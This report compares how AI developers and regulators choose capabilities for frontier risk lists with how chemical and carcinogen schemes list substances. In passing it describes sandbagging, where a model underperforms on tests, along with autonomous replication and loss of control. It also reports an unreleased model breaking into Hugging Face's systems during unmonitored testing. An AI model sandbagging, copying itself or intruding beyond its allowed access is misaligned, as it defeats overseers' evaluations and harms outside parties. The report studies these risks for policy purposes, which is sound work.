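# Criteria for Adding, Keeping and Removing Capabilities on Frontier AI Risk Lists

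## What a risk list does and why its membership matters

A frontier risk list is the set of capabilities or risks that an AI developer or regulator singles out for testing and safeguards because they could lead to severe harm. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The lists are short. OpenAI's list, adopted in April 2025, has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

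Companies began publishing such lists in September 2023, in longer documents called frontier safety policies. The research organisation METR counted twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common categories were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some companies covered large-scale persuasion, models that deceive their developers, or autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and keeps itself running.

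The lists disagree, and they also change. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off its list. Three months later the European Commission released a code of practice under which developers of the most advanced models must assess harmful manipulation, which covers much of the same ground. Either one of them made a mistake or they were measuring different things, and nobody can tell which without criteria for adding, keeping and removing entries. Bodies that classify chemicals and carcinogens have been writing and revising such criteria for about half a century, so this report compares AI risk lists with theirs.

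### What an entry triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls an entry with the full set of duties a Tracked Category. For each one, staff write a threat model describing how the capability could lead to severe harm. They use it to set two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are the levels of ability at which safeguards become obligatory. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests for these thresholds before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the results and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, for instance by outside experts.

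A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI may release it, and in all three categories it also needs tighter security. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI plans no release, and the company must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions after receiving the committee's recommendations. For major releases, the company publishes the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead, redacting where it thinks necessary.

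A company has to test for a capability if its category is on the risk list, and the thresholds within that category determine when the company has to act on the results. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical cybersecurity threshold for the first time. Given suitable tools and access, the model, Astra, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong and no human directs each step. Cybersecurity was already on the list, so the list's membership did not change.

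OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its safety framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it would revise the framework with outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The European code has the AI Act behind it, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is not, and regulators presume that a company following the code complies. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the duties in the code's safety chapter. A signatory must always assess four specified systemic risks:

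- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For each of the four listed risks, the company runs evaluations, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. It is supposed to release the model only when every risk is at an acceptable level, although it chooses that level itself. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a risk outside the four can still be examined, but only if someone at the company thinks of it.

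The public sees less under the code than under OpenAI's own policy. The code requires companies to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate the risk. CSET considers this a weakness of the chapter.

A company can also list a risk without committing to do much about it. NVIDIA names persuasion and manipulation among its potential risks, yet METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a release in NVIDIA's policy. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed. The number of companies that list a risk is therefore a poor guide to how many would hold back a model because of it.

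When OpenAI drops a category entirely, staff no longer have to test each new model for it, test results for it can no longer delay a release under the framework, and the public loses the regular results. A company may still forbid a use in its terms, train its models to refuse, and look for abuse after release. OpenAI also has a middle tier, Research Categories, for capabilities it studies without the full set of thresholds and tests. The loss of testing is probably the most serious consequence of removal, because the tests would have produced much of the evidence for putting the category back.

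### Hazard, exposure and risk

A substance's hazard is the harm it can do. Drain cleaner can burn skin and blind an eye, and that hazard is the same whether the bottle is in a locked cupboard or on a nursery floor. Exposure is how much of the substance people come into contact with, how often, and who those people are. Risk combines hazard and exposure into the probability and size of the harm, which is tiny when the bottle is in the locked cupboard but considerable when it is on the nursery floor.

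Chemical regulators depend on the distinction between hazard and risk but still have trouble explaining it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer" and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. Although the purpose of IARC's assessment series was to identify hazards, its title referred to evaluating carcinogenic "risks" until the agency corrected it in 2019.

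In a newsletter, IARC (2025) explained that tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, its highest group, because the evidence that each can cause cancer is convincing. But long-term smoking carries a much higher risk of cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat. The group is based on the strength of the evidence, so smokers can't use it to work out how likely they are to get cancer.

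For AI, the hazard is what a model can do, and exposure is who has access to that capability, at what scale and behind which safeguards. A model that can break into well-defended networks is the same hazard whether it is on a server open to ten vetted researchers or free to download, but the download is much riskier. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference, since releasing the weights of an existing model (the numbers that make up the trained network, which let anyone run it) could count as a new deployment that needs assessment, even though the model had not changed.

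Unlike the strength of a drain cleaner, a model's measured ability can rise after release as people build better tools around it and learn how to get more out of it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters for listing because a finding that an AI hazard is absent goes out of date faster than the same finding about a chemical.

### The chemical schemes

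The schemes used for comparison differ most in the consequences of listing, which range from no legal effect to factory inspections.

Some risk lists are only advisory, such as the IARC Monographs. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes independent scientists to judge how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer. It publishes their conclusions but makes no recommendations about regulation or legislation, which it leaves to governments.

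The US Report on Carcinogens has a similar purpose and more consequences. Congress ordered it in 1978, and the federal National Toxicology Program prepares it for the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition* (2021) has 256 listings, 64 for known human carcinogens and 192 for substances "reasonably anticipated" to be carcinogenic. Agencies don't have to act on a listing, but many have tied their own rules to the report. A listing can therefore oblige employers to label containers, hand out safety data sheets and train workers, and can directly trigger a ban on dumping the material at sea. Since 1987, federal and state agencies have cited the report in more than 145 regulations.

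California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people they expose to listed chemicals. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) runs the programme, and its *Proposition 65 in Plain Language* reports that the list has grown to over 800 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. Businesses have twelve months after a chemical is listed to start warning, according to *What is Proposition 65?*, a guide from SMCCD, a Californian college district. A chemical is listed for its hazard, but the duty to warn also depends on exposure. Under the exemptions described in OEHHA's *About Proposition 65*, businesses need not warn if exposure is low enough to pose no significant risk of cancer, or is well below the levels linked to reproductive harm.

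The European Chemicals Agency and the European Commission run the European Union's two main schemes for chemicals. Under the CLP (classification, labelling and packaging) regulation, suppliers must label officially classified substances with the matching hazard symbols and statements. Under REACH, the EU's general law on registering and controlling chemicals, companies must inform customers about a substance "of very high concern". The substance may later move to a list of those that companies cannot use after a set date without authorisation.

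Two treaties attach the strongest obligations to listing. The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. Its member governments decide together what to list, and a listing commits them to eliminate or restrict production and use, or to cut unintended releases. The Chemical Weapons Convention, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Scheduled chemicals are subject to declarations and inspections, with the tightest limits on those that have little use outside weapons.

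The American carcinogen report is a useful precedent for AI because it has no legal force of its own but gained some once other bodies attached duties to it. Something similar has started to happen with the companies' lists. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. Its categories do not match those of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI now works with two lists, and harmful manipulation is on only one of them.

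### Two ways to get a list wrong

A risk list can include something harmless (a false alarm) or leave out something harmful (a miss). Given the same evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, a body that demands stronger proof before it lists anything will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real hazards.

The two mistakes harm different people. A false alarm first harms whoever makes the product. A chemical manufacturer pays for labels and reformulation and loses sales, and its customers may lose a useful substance. The American Chemistry Council, the US industry's trade association, has complained that IARC abolished its group for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans", so the best result a chemical can now get is "not classifiable". The council's members have an obvious interest in the matter, but the gap is real. When a scheme has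 no way to clear a substance, the substance stays under suspicion however much reassuring evidence comes in.

Listing a capability means more testing, more computing and delays for an AI developer. OpenAI's response to its cybersecurity problems in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the scale. The Next Web reported that new monitoring added roughly 20% to computing costs where it ran, that the company paused about two weeks of training, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI had good reason to think this hazard was real, but a mistaken finding at the same level could cause similar expense and delay. It would also harm users, such as security researchers whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer.

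When a list omits a serious risk, the harm falls mostly on those who had no part in the decision, such as a worker who develops cancer decades after handling an unlisted solvent, or a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down. Misjudging a model can also affect outsiders, even when the relevant category is on the list. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list at the time, but monitoring was not running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

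A company that writes its own list therefore bears the burden of most false alarms but only part of the damage from its misses, which gives it a reason to keep the list short. CSET makes the related point that commercial interests can easily get in the way of caution when companies leave risk limits undefined. Regulators probably have the opposite incentive, since they bear little of the burden of the precautions they order and take much of the blame for a disaster. These incentives don't prove that a particular decision was wrong, but they are grounds for asking to see the reasons in writing.

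OpenAI reports in the governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It has therefore been willing to accept false alarms within a category. It does not apply this presumption when deciding which capabilities to list. Uncertainty counts against full listing at that stage, because a capability that needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously goes to the Research Categories.

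## The criteria that AI developers and regulators use now

OpenAI's first risk list had no entry criteria. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Staff were to test models in each category and rate the risk before and after safeguards on a four-step scale from Low to Critical. The framework included a rationale for each step, explaining why a given level of hacking ability would be worrying, for example, but not why hacking was on the list and some other danger was not.

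A category could stay on this list with a rating of Low, which meant the danger was not yet significant. OpenAI could therefore watch a capability for years before it had to restrict anything.

OpenAI also conceded that its four categories were almost certainly incomplete, and it promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that this arrangement was valuable because it gave threats a place on the list before anyone could name them. The 2025 framework has no such place. Its first criterion requires an identifiable causal pathway to harm, which an unidentified risk cannot have. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels at the same time, saying that they had played no part in its operations. The commentary also disagrees with that decision, because the lower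 levels had given people a scale for comparing models.

### Meta's four criteria and OpenAI's five

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sets explicit entry criteria. Meta first asks which catastrophes a model could make possible, then which abilities the model would need. An outcome belongs in the framework if it meets all four criteria: it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two areas met them, cybersecurity (in which Meta included very large-scale fraud and scams) and chemical and biological weapons.

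Two months later OpenAI adopted five criteria, with a footnote saying that Meta's framework had partly informed them. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
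4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost, using the tools available without frontier AI (in 2021, for example).
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it.

OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion, which is the biggest change from Meta's version. Meta had included it in plausibility by requiring at least one threat scenario that testers could simulate. OpenAI also quantified severity and suggested a date for the comparison in the fourth criterion. The date matters because AI keeps changing what "existing tools" can do. If each new model were compared with last year's, a dangerous capability could stop counting as new because AI systems already had it.

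Biological weapons show how the test is meant to apply. In the causal pathway, a model coaches a person with basic technical training until they can make a working pathogen and use it in an attack. OpenAI can measure a model's progress along this pathway with questions on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. An attack could kill thousands of people, and nobody could reverse the deaths. The harm would be net new if the same person could not have caused it with a search engine and textbooks in 2021. This reasoning is a reconstruction, because the framework contains threat models for biology and cybersecurity but doesn't assess either against each of the five criteria.

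OpenAI came closer to doing so for AI self-improvement. Its 2023 list had a single category for model autonomy, which it split into three in 2025. It said it tracked self-improvement because a hard-to-observe acceleration in AI progress was a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. It added that the consequences could be severe and that the tests differed from those for other kinds of autonomy. These reasons cover all five criteria only loosely, but a reader can see which claims OpenAI would have to retract if it removed the category.

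### The Research Categories

OpenAI placed the other two parts of model autonomy in its middle tier, the Research Categories. These are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but fail at least one of the five criteria. OpenAI promises to develop their threat models, work on better tests and share summaries of the findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies changing the framework.

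Capabilities entered OpenAI's five Research Categories in two ways. Some, such as autonomous replication, need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and OpenAI names promotion to a Tracked Category as the likely next step for autonomous replication. Nuclear and radiological capability was part of the CBRN category in 2023, but OpenAI moved it down because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the threat by itself. OpenAI also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Although OpenAI doesn't use these labels, its first reason concerns measurability and its second concerns plausibility.

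Other capabilities are in the tier because they do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against other risks. The clearest case is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. This can make a test for bioweapons knowledge worthless. OpenAI plans to find ways of testing that overcome the behaviour, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Better measurement would not necessarily move sandbagging to the top tier, since it would still cause no severe harm directly.

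The middle tier can have practical effects. For example, if a model reaches the High threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require the case for its safeguards to hold up even if the model tries to undermine them. OpenAI placed persuasion in neither tier, stating that it did not fit the criteria but not which criterion it failed.

### Criteria in European and Californian law

The EU's code of practice combines a fixed list of risks with a method for finding others. Appendix 1 names five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company looks for risks of these types that its model might cause, then examines the characteristics of each one.

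The three essential characteristics come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

Six more characteristics contribute to the case without being necessary:

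- the risk grows with the model's capability
- it grows with the model's reach, such as its number of users
- it can materialise quickly
- it can set off other risks
- the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage

The four specified risks bypass this examination, and the appendix defines them without explaining how each one meets the characteristics.

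California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form from another source, an exclusion that partly overlaps with the "net new" criterion.

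| | Meta (2025) | OpenAI (2025) | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to AI | Causal pathway that testers can simulate | Causal pathway | Specific to the most advanced models | Foreseeable and material contribution |
| Size of harm | Large-scale and devastating | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion, in one incident |
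| Novelty | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible without frontier AI, for example in 2021 | No separate test | Excludes information already public |
| Measurability | Part of plausibility | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Speed or irreversibility | One of the two required | One of the two required | Both count, neither required | Not required |

A harm that builds up slowly and that society could repair does not meet the companies' criteria, but it could still count as systemic under the European code. A harm that nobody knows how to test for fails OpenAI's criteria but could meet both sets of legal criteria. The criteria differ enough that two careful bodies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

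OpenAI now has to work with both kinds of criteria. Its governance framework, written for regulators, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The risk of an accident that killed 200 people would therefore count as systemic, but 200 deaths is far below the threshold in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

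OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation because the European code does. But OpenAI has not yet set risk tiers for manipulation or a threshold that could delay a model, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before.

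### Lists without entry criteria

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft have all given some reasons for their choices, but none has published a checklist like Meta's or OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. In the September 2025 update that added harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. The overall approach is more useful for setting thresholds once someone has proposed a danger than for deciding whether a borderline danger belongs on the list.

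In its earlier policy, Anthropic justified its categories by describing how it chose them, through commissioned research, conversations with experts and other companies, and forecasts. It left out persuasion because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, covers producing chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and automating research in key fields. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but they appear in a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the Californian law. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has one list of its own and another for regulators.

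Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It names CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. This criterion justifies including all three, but it is so broad that it would be hard to use to exclude anything.

Meta also expanded its list in April 2026, adding loss of control when it replaced its original document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

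| List | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | Cyber | AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Research tier | Yes | Yes | Research tier | No |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Yes | Yes, threat models unfinished | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes, partly exploratory | Exploratory |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Yes |
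| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Yes | No | No threshold | Yes | As sabotage | No |
| Meta, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under autonomy | Under autonomy | No |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate entry | Yes | Yes |
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes, if autonomous | No | Yes | No |

All AI developers and regulators list chemical and biological weapons, and nearly all list cyberattacks. They disagree mostly about nuclear weapons, where the evidence is secret, and manipulation, where the harm is diffuse. Some differences are only in labelling. For example, one company treats AI research as its own category, while another treats it as a kind of autonomy.

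### Getting off a list

None of these developers appears to have a separate test for removing an entry. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and presumably applies the five entry criteria again. Because an entry must meet all five, it can be removed if it fails one. OpenAI first used the criteria partly for removal, demoting nuclear capability and dropping persuasion in the same document that introduced them.

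OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a risk category if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI has set no such conditions for dropping a category altogether, although that is a larger step.

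Signatories of the European code can't remove any of the four specified risks. They can decide that another risk is not systemic, based on the same characteristics they would use to classify it as systemic.

### The promised revision of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's criteria may soon change. In August 2026, the company said it would "evolve" its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite and reported that most of the document dates back to 2023, though the entry criteria first appeared in April 2025.

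OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of the computers that models train on. The company wants the revised framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. The changes have little to do with which categories belong on the list, and OpenAI did not mention restoring persuasion or changing the five criteria.

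OpenAI had not published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. Its *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November includes an update to the rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, still assesses models in the three categories of April 2025. According to the ratings quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models in the release reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached High for self-improvement.

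In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI is preparing a second framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply whether or not the model had crossed a threshold in a listed category, so the list would have less influence over whether OpenAI examines a model, though it could still determine which dangers the examiners look for.

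## Choosing whether to list by hazard or by exposure-weighted risk

A risk list can include an item because it is able to cause harm (listing by hazard) or because it causes enough harm in actual use to deserve attention (listing by risk). The body that keeps the list has to choose between these before it grades any evidence, because the choice determines which evidence matters. Under either approach it has to find out what the item can do, but to list by risk it also has to find out how many people encounter the item, how often, and what protects them.

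### Processed meat and aspartame

IARC lists by hazard alone, so its highest group includes both processed meat and tobacco smoking. It made the decision on processed meat in October 2015, after convening 22 experts from 10 countries to consider more than 800 studies of red and processed meat (IARC, 2015). The experts concluded that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day, about one hot dog, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%.

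That percentage is relative to a person's existing risk. If 50 of every 1,000 people would get colorectal cancer anyway, a daily hot dog for all 1,000 would raise the total to 59. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*.

The death tolls differ just as much. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A issued on the day of the decision, attributes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat. It attributes about 1 million to tobacco, 600,000 to alcohol and more than 200,000 to air pollution.

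IARC put red meat in Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic"), one group below processed meat, because the experts could not rule out other explanations for its link with cancer. But WHO reports that if the link is causal, diets high in red meat could be responsible for 50,000 cancer deaths a year, more than the figure for processed meat. Red meat may therefore cause more deaths despite being in the lower group, and anyone who used the groups to decide which meat to tackle first could easily get the order wrong.

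In July 2023, two bodies published assessments of the sweetener aspartame on the same day. IARC assessed the hazard and classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B), citing limited evidence that it causes a type of liver cancer. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, assessed the risk and kept its daily intake limit at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

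IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), a joint press release, converts the daily limit into cans of diet drink. A 70-kilogram adult can consume 70 × 40 = 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day. At 200 to 300 milligrams per can, this adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

The two findings are compatible, because IARC uses Group 2B for limited and unconvincing evidence, and JECFA also found the evidence for cancer in humans unconvincing. Readers might have given up diet drinks if they saw only IARC's finding, or not learned that the question was still open if they saw only JECFA's. The joint release put both conclusions in one sentence. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a model's capability rating next to an estimate of how many people have access to the capability and how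 well the safeguards hold.

### Schemes that combine hazard and exposure

Congress requires the US Report on Carcinogens to list carcinogens to which a "significant number" of US residents are exposed and to estimate how many people that is, but the statute does not define "significant". The National Toxicology Program rarely has the data to count exposed people, so it looks at production, uses, workplace exposure, releases into the environment and measurements of chemicals in people's bodies. It keeps some banned or restricted substances on the list, such as the pesticide mirex, because they persist in the environment or because people exposed earlier may still develop cancer.

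The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complains in *The Report on Carcinogens* that the programme "functionally ignores exposure". This is partly fair, because the test is only a requirement for listing, and a substance that millions of people encounter ranks no higher than one encountered by a few thousand factory workers. But the complaint goes too far, since the programme does collect exposure data for each substance, and the data may support only a crude requirement.

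Under California's Proposition 65, exposure matters only after a chemical has been listed. A business does not have to warn about a listed carcinogen if the exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for 70 years. For chemicals that harm reproduction, it does not have to warn if the exposure is no more than one-thousandth of the highest level at which studies have found no effect.

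This arrangement is sensible in principle, but the business has to prove that it qualifies. The list has over 800 chemicals, and OEHHA has calculated just over 300 exposure levels below which businesses are safe from prosecution. Where no such level exists, a business must either show that the exposure is low enough or print the warning. Calculating exposure can be very complex, private citizens can sue, and penalties run up to $2,500 per violation per day. OEHHA discourages unnecessary warnings, but a cautious lawyer would probably recommend one anyway. A scheme that considers exposure only after listing needs someone with both the means and the incentive to estimate it.

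The European Union also classifies substances by their intrinsic properties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, generally allows a substance to be restricted only when it poses an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment. Regulators must also consider the restriction's economic and social impact, including whether alternatives exist.

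As it stood in 2011, the same article also allowed the European Commission to propose restricting consumer use of any substance in the top two categories for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, without the usual risk assessment procedure. For these substances, the hazard classification largely took the place of a risk finding.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, objects to this in *Action 4 Avoid overly simplistic assessment use targeted restrictions instead* (2025). Its example is nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which suppliers could no longer sell to the general public, alone or in mixtures, once the EU had classified it as presumed to harm reproduction. Cefic calls such bans automatic, although the 2011 text left the Commission to decide whether to propose one. Cefic is right, however, that the shortcut bypasses the usual assessment of risks, costs and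 alternatives.

### Three reasons for disagreeing about glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller long sold as Roundup, is the best-known case of official bodies disagreeing about whether a substance causes cancer. IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it not likely to cause cancer in humans, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA.

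The common explanation that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk can't account for the whole dispute over glyphosate. That difference can lead to different conclusions, as it did for aspartame, but the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) also assessed glyphosate's hazard. According to ChemistryViews' *Existing Classification of Glyphosate Should be Maintained*, the committee considered only the substance's potential to cause harm and left exposure to the European Food Safety Authority. It kept the existing classifications for serious eye damage and harm to aquatic life, and concluded that the evidence did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. The committee adopted this opinion by consensus (ECHA, 2022).

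The two agencies therefore disagree about the evidence. IARC's experts used only publicly available studies, whereas European regulators also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. The agencies also grade evidence by different rules, so adding exposure data would not resolve their disagreement.

A third kind of dispute is over what the law should do with a finding. California listed glyphosate under Proposition 65 because of IARC's classification, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Prop 65 What Happens in California Isn't Staying in California* (2023). Farm groups and the manufacturer, Monsanto, sued in 2017 to stop the cancer warnings that the listing would require. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in their favour. A state may compel businesses to print purely factual and uncontroversial statements, but the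 majority held that this warning didn't qualify because so many regulators disagreed with IARC. Glyphosate stayed on the list, but California couldn't enforce the warning.

The US Supreme Court went further on 25 June 2026, when it ruled 7–2 for Monsanto (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, because the label carried no cancer warning. Federal pesticide law forbids states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. The majority treated the label as the federal requirement because the EPA had approved it without a cancer warning and the manufacturer could not change it without permission.

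Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, disagreed, arguing that federal law required what it always had, that labels not be misleading, and that Missouri's rule merely repeated this. According to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026), she wrote that the decision left Durnell without a remedy.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on free speech and the Supreme Court ruled on who controls a label, so neither court decided whether glyphosate causes cancer. A scientist could agree with both rulings or with Justice Jackson, whether or not they think IARC was right.

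Two bodies may publish different AI risk lists because they are asking different questions, because they read the evidence differently, or because they agree about the danger but disagree about what developers should have to do. Only the second is a scientific dispute that better tests could settle. If a body states separately what question it asked, how it read the evidence and what it thinks developers should have to do, readers can much more easily tell why its list differs from another.

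### The case against hazard-only lists

Boobis and colleagues published the best-known attack in 2016, arguing that dividing chemicals into carcinogens and non-carcinogens was an outdated idea from the 1970s that put processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. Largely the same group of toxicologists has since developed the argument in two papers. One member works for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, but the potency data the group relies on come from published animal studies.

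Their main complaint is about potency, meaning how much of a substance it takes to produce the effect. Substances classified as carcinogens differ in potency by up to seven orders of magnitude, so one may be ten million times as potent as another. IARC's groups ignore these differences, as Doe, Boobis and colleagues point out in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* (2021). They distinguish three ways of recording a hazard:

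- a yes-or-no label
- a few bands, based on how severe the effect is or how small a dose produces it
- a continuous scale, from which regulators can calculate a safe dose

European law already uses bands for skin irritation and lethal poisoning. For cancer, it uses what amounts to a yes-or-no label, whose categories reflect only how good the evidence is. The 2021 paper concludes that the long dispute over hazard and risk is really about labels that are too coarse.

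Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022), in *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, propose a replacement with three categories. They combine potency with the way a chemical contributes to cancer:

| Daily dose at which effects begin, per kg of body weight | Causes mutations directly | Promotes cancer in another specific way | Damages tissue, which leads to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
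| Under 1 mg | A | A | B |
| 1 to 100 mg | A | B | C |
| Over 100 mg | B | C | C |

Category A would bring strict controls, possibly including bans. In categories B and C, regulators would set safe levels of exposure. Aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds, damages DNA and has effects at about 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, so it belongs in category A.

The argument about potency is convincing wherever the law attaches the same restrictions to every entry. It is less convincing as a criticism of IARC, which attaches no restrictions. It also supports listing by risk less than it first appears to, because the table doesn't include exposure. The 2022 proposal is still a hazard list, though a more detailed one, because the amount of a chemical needed to cause cancer is a property of the chemical, whoever uses it.

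AI developers with capability thresholds already have something like these bands. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can do the same against strongly defended targets. NVIDIA's policy names risks without thresholds, so it is closer to a yes-or-no label, and the toxicologists' criticism applies more to it.

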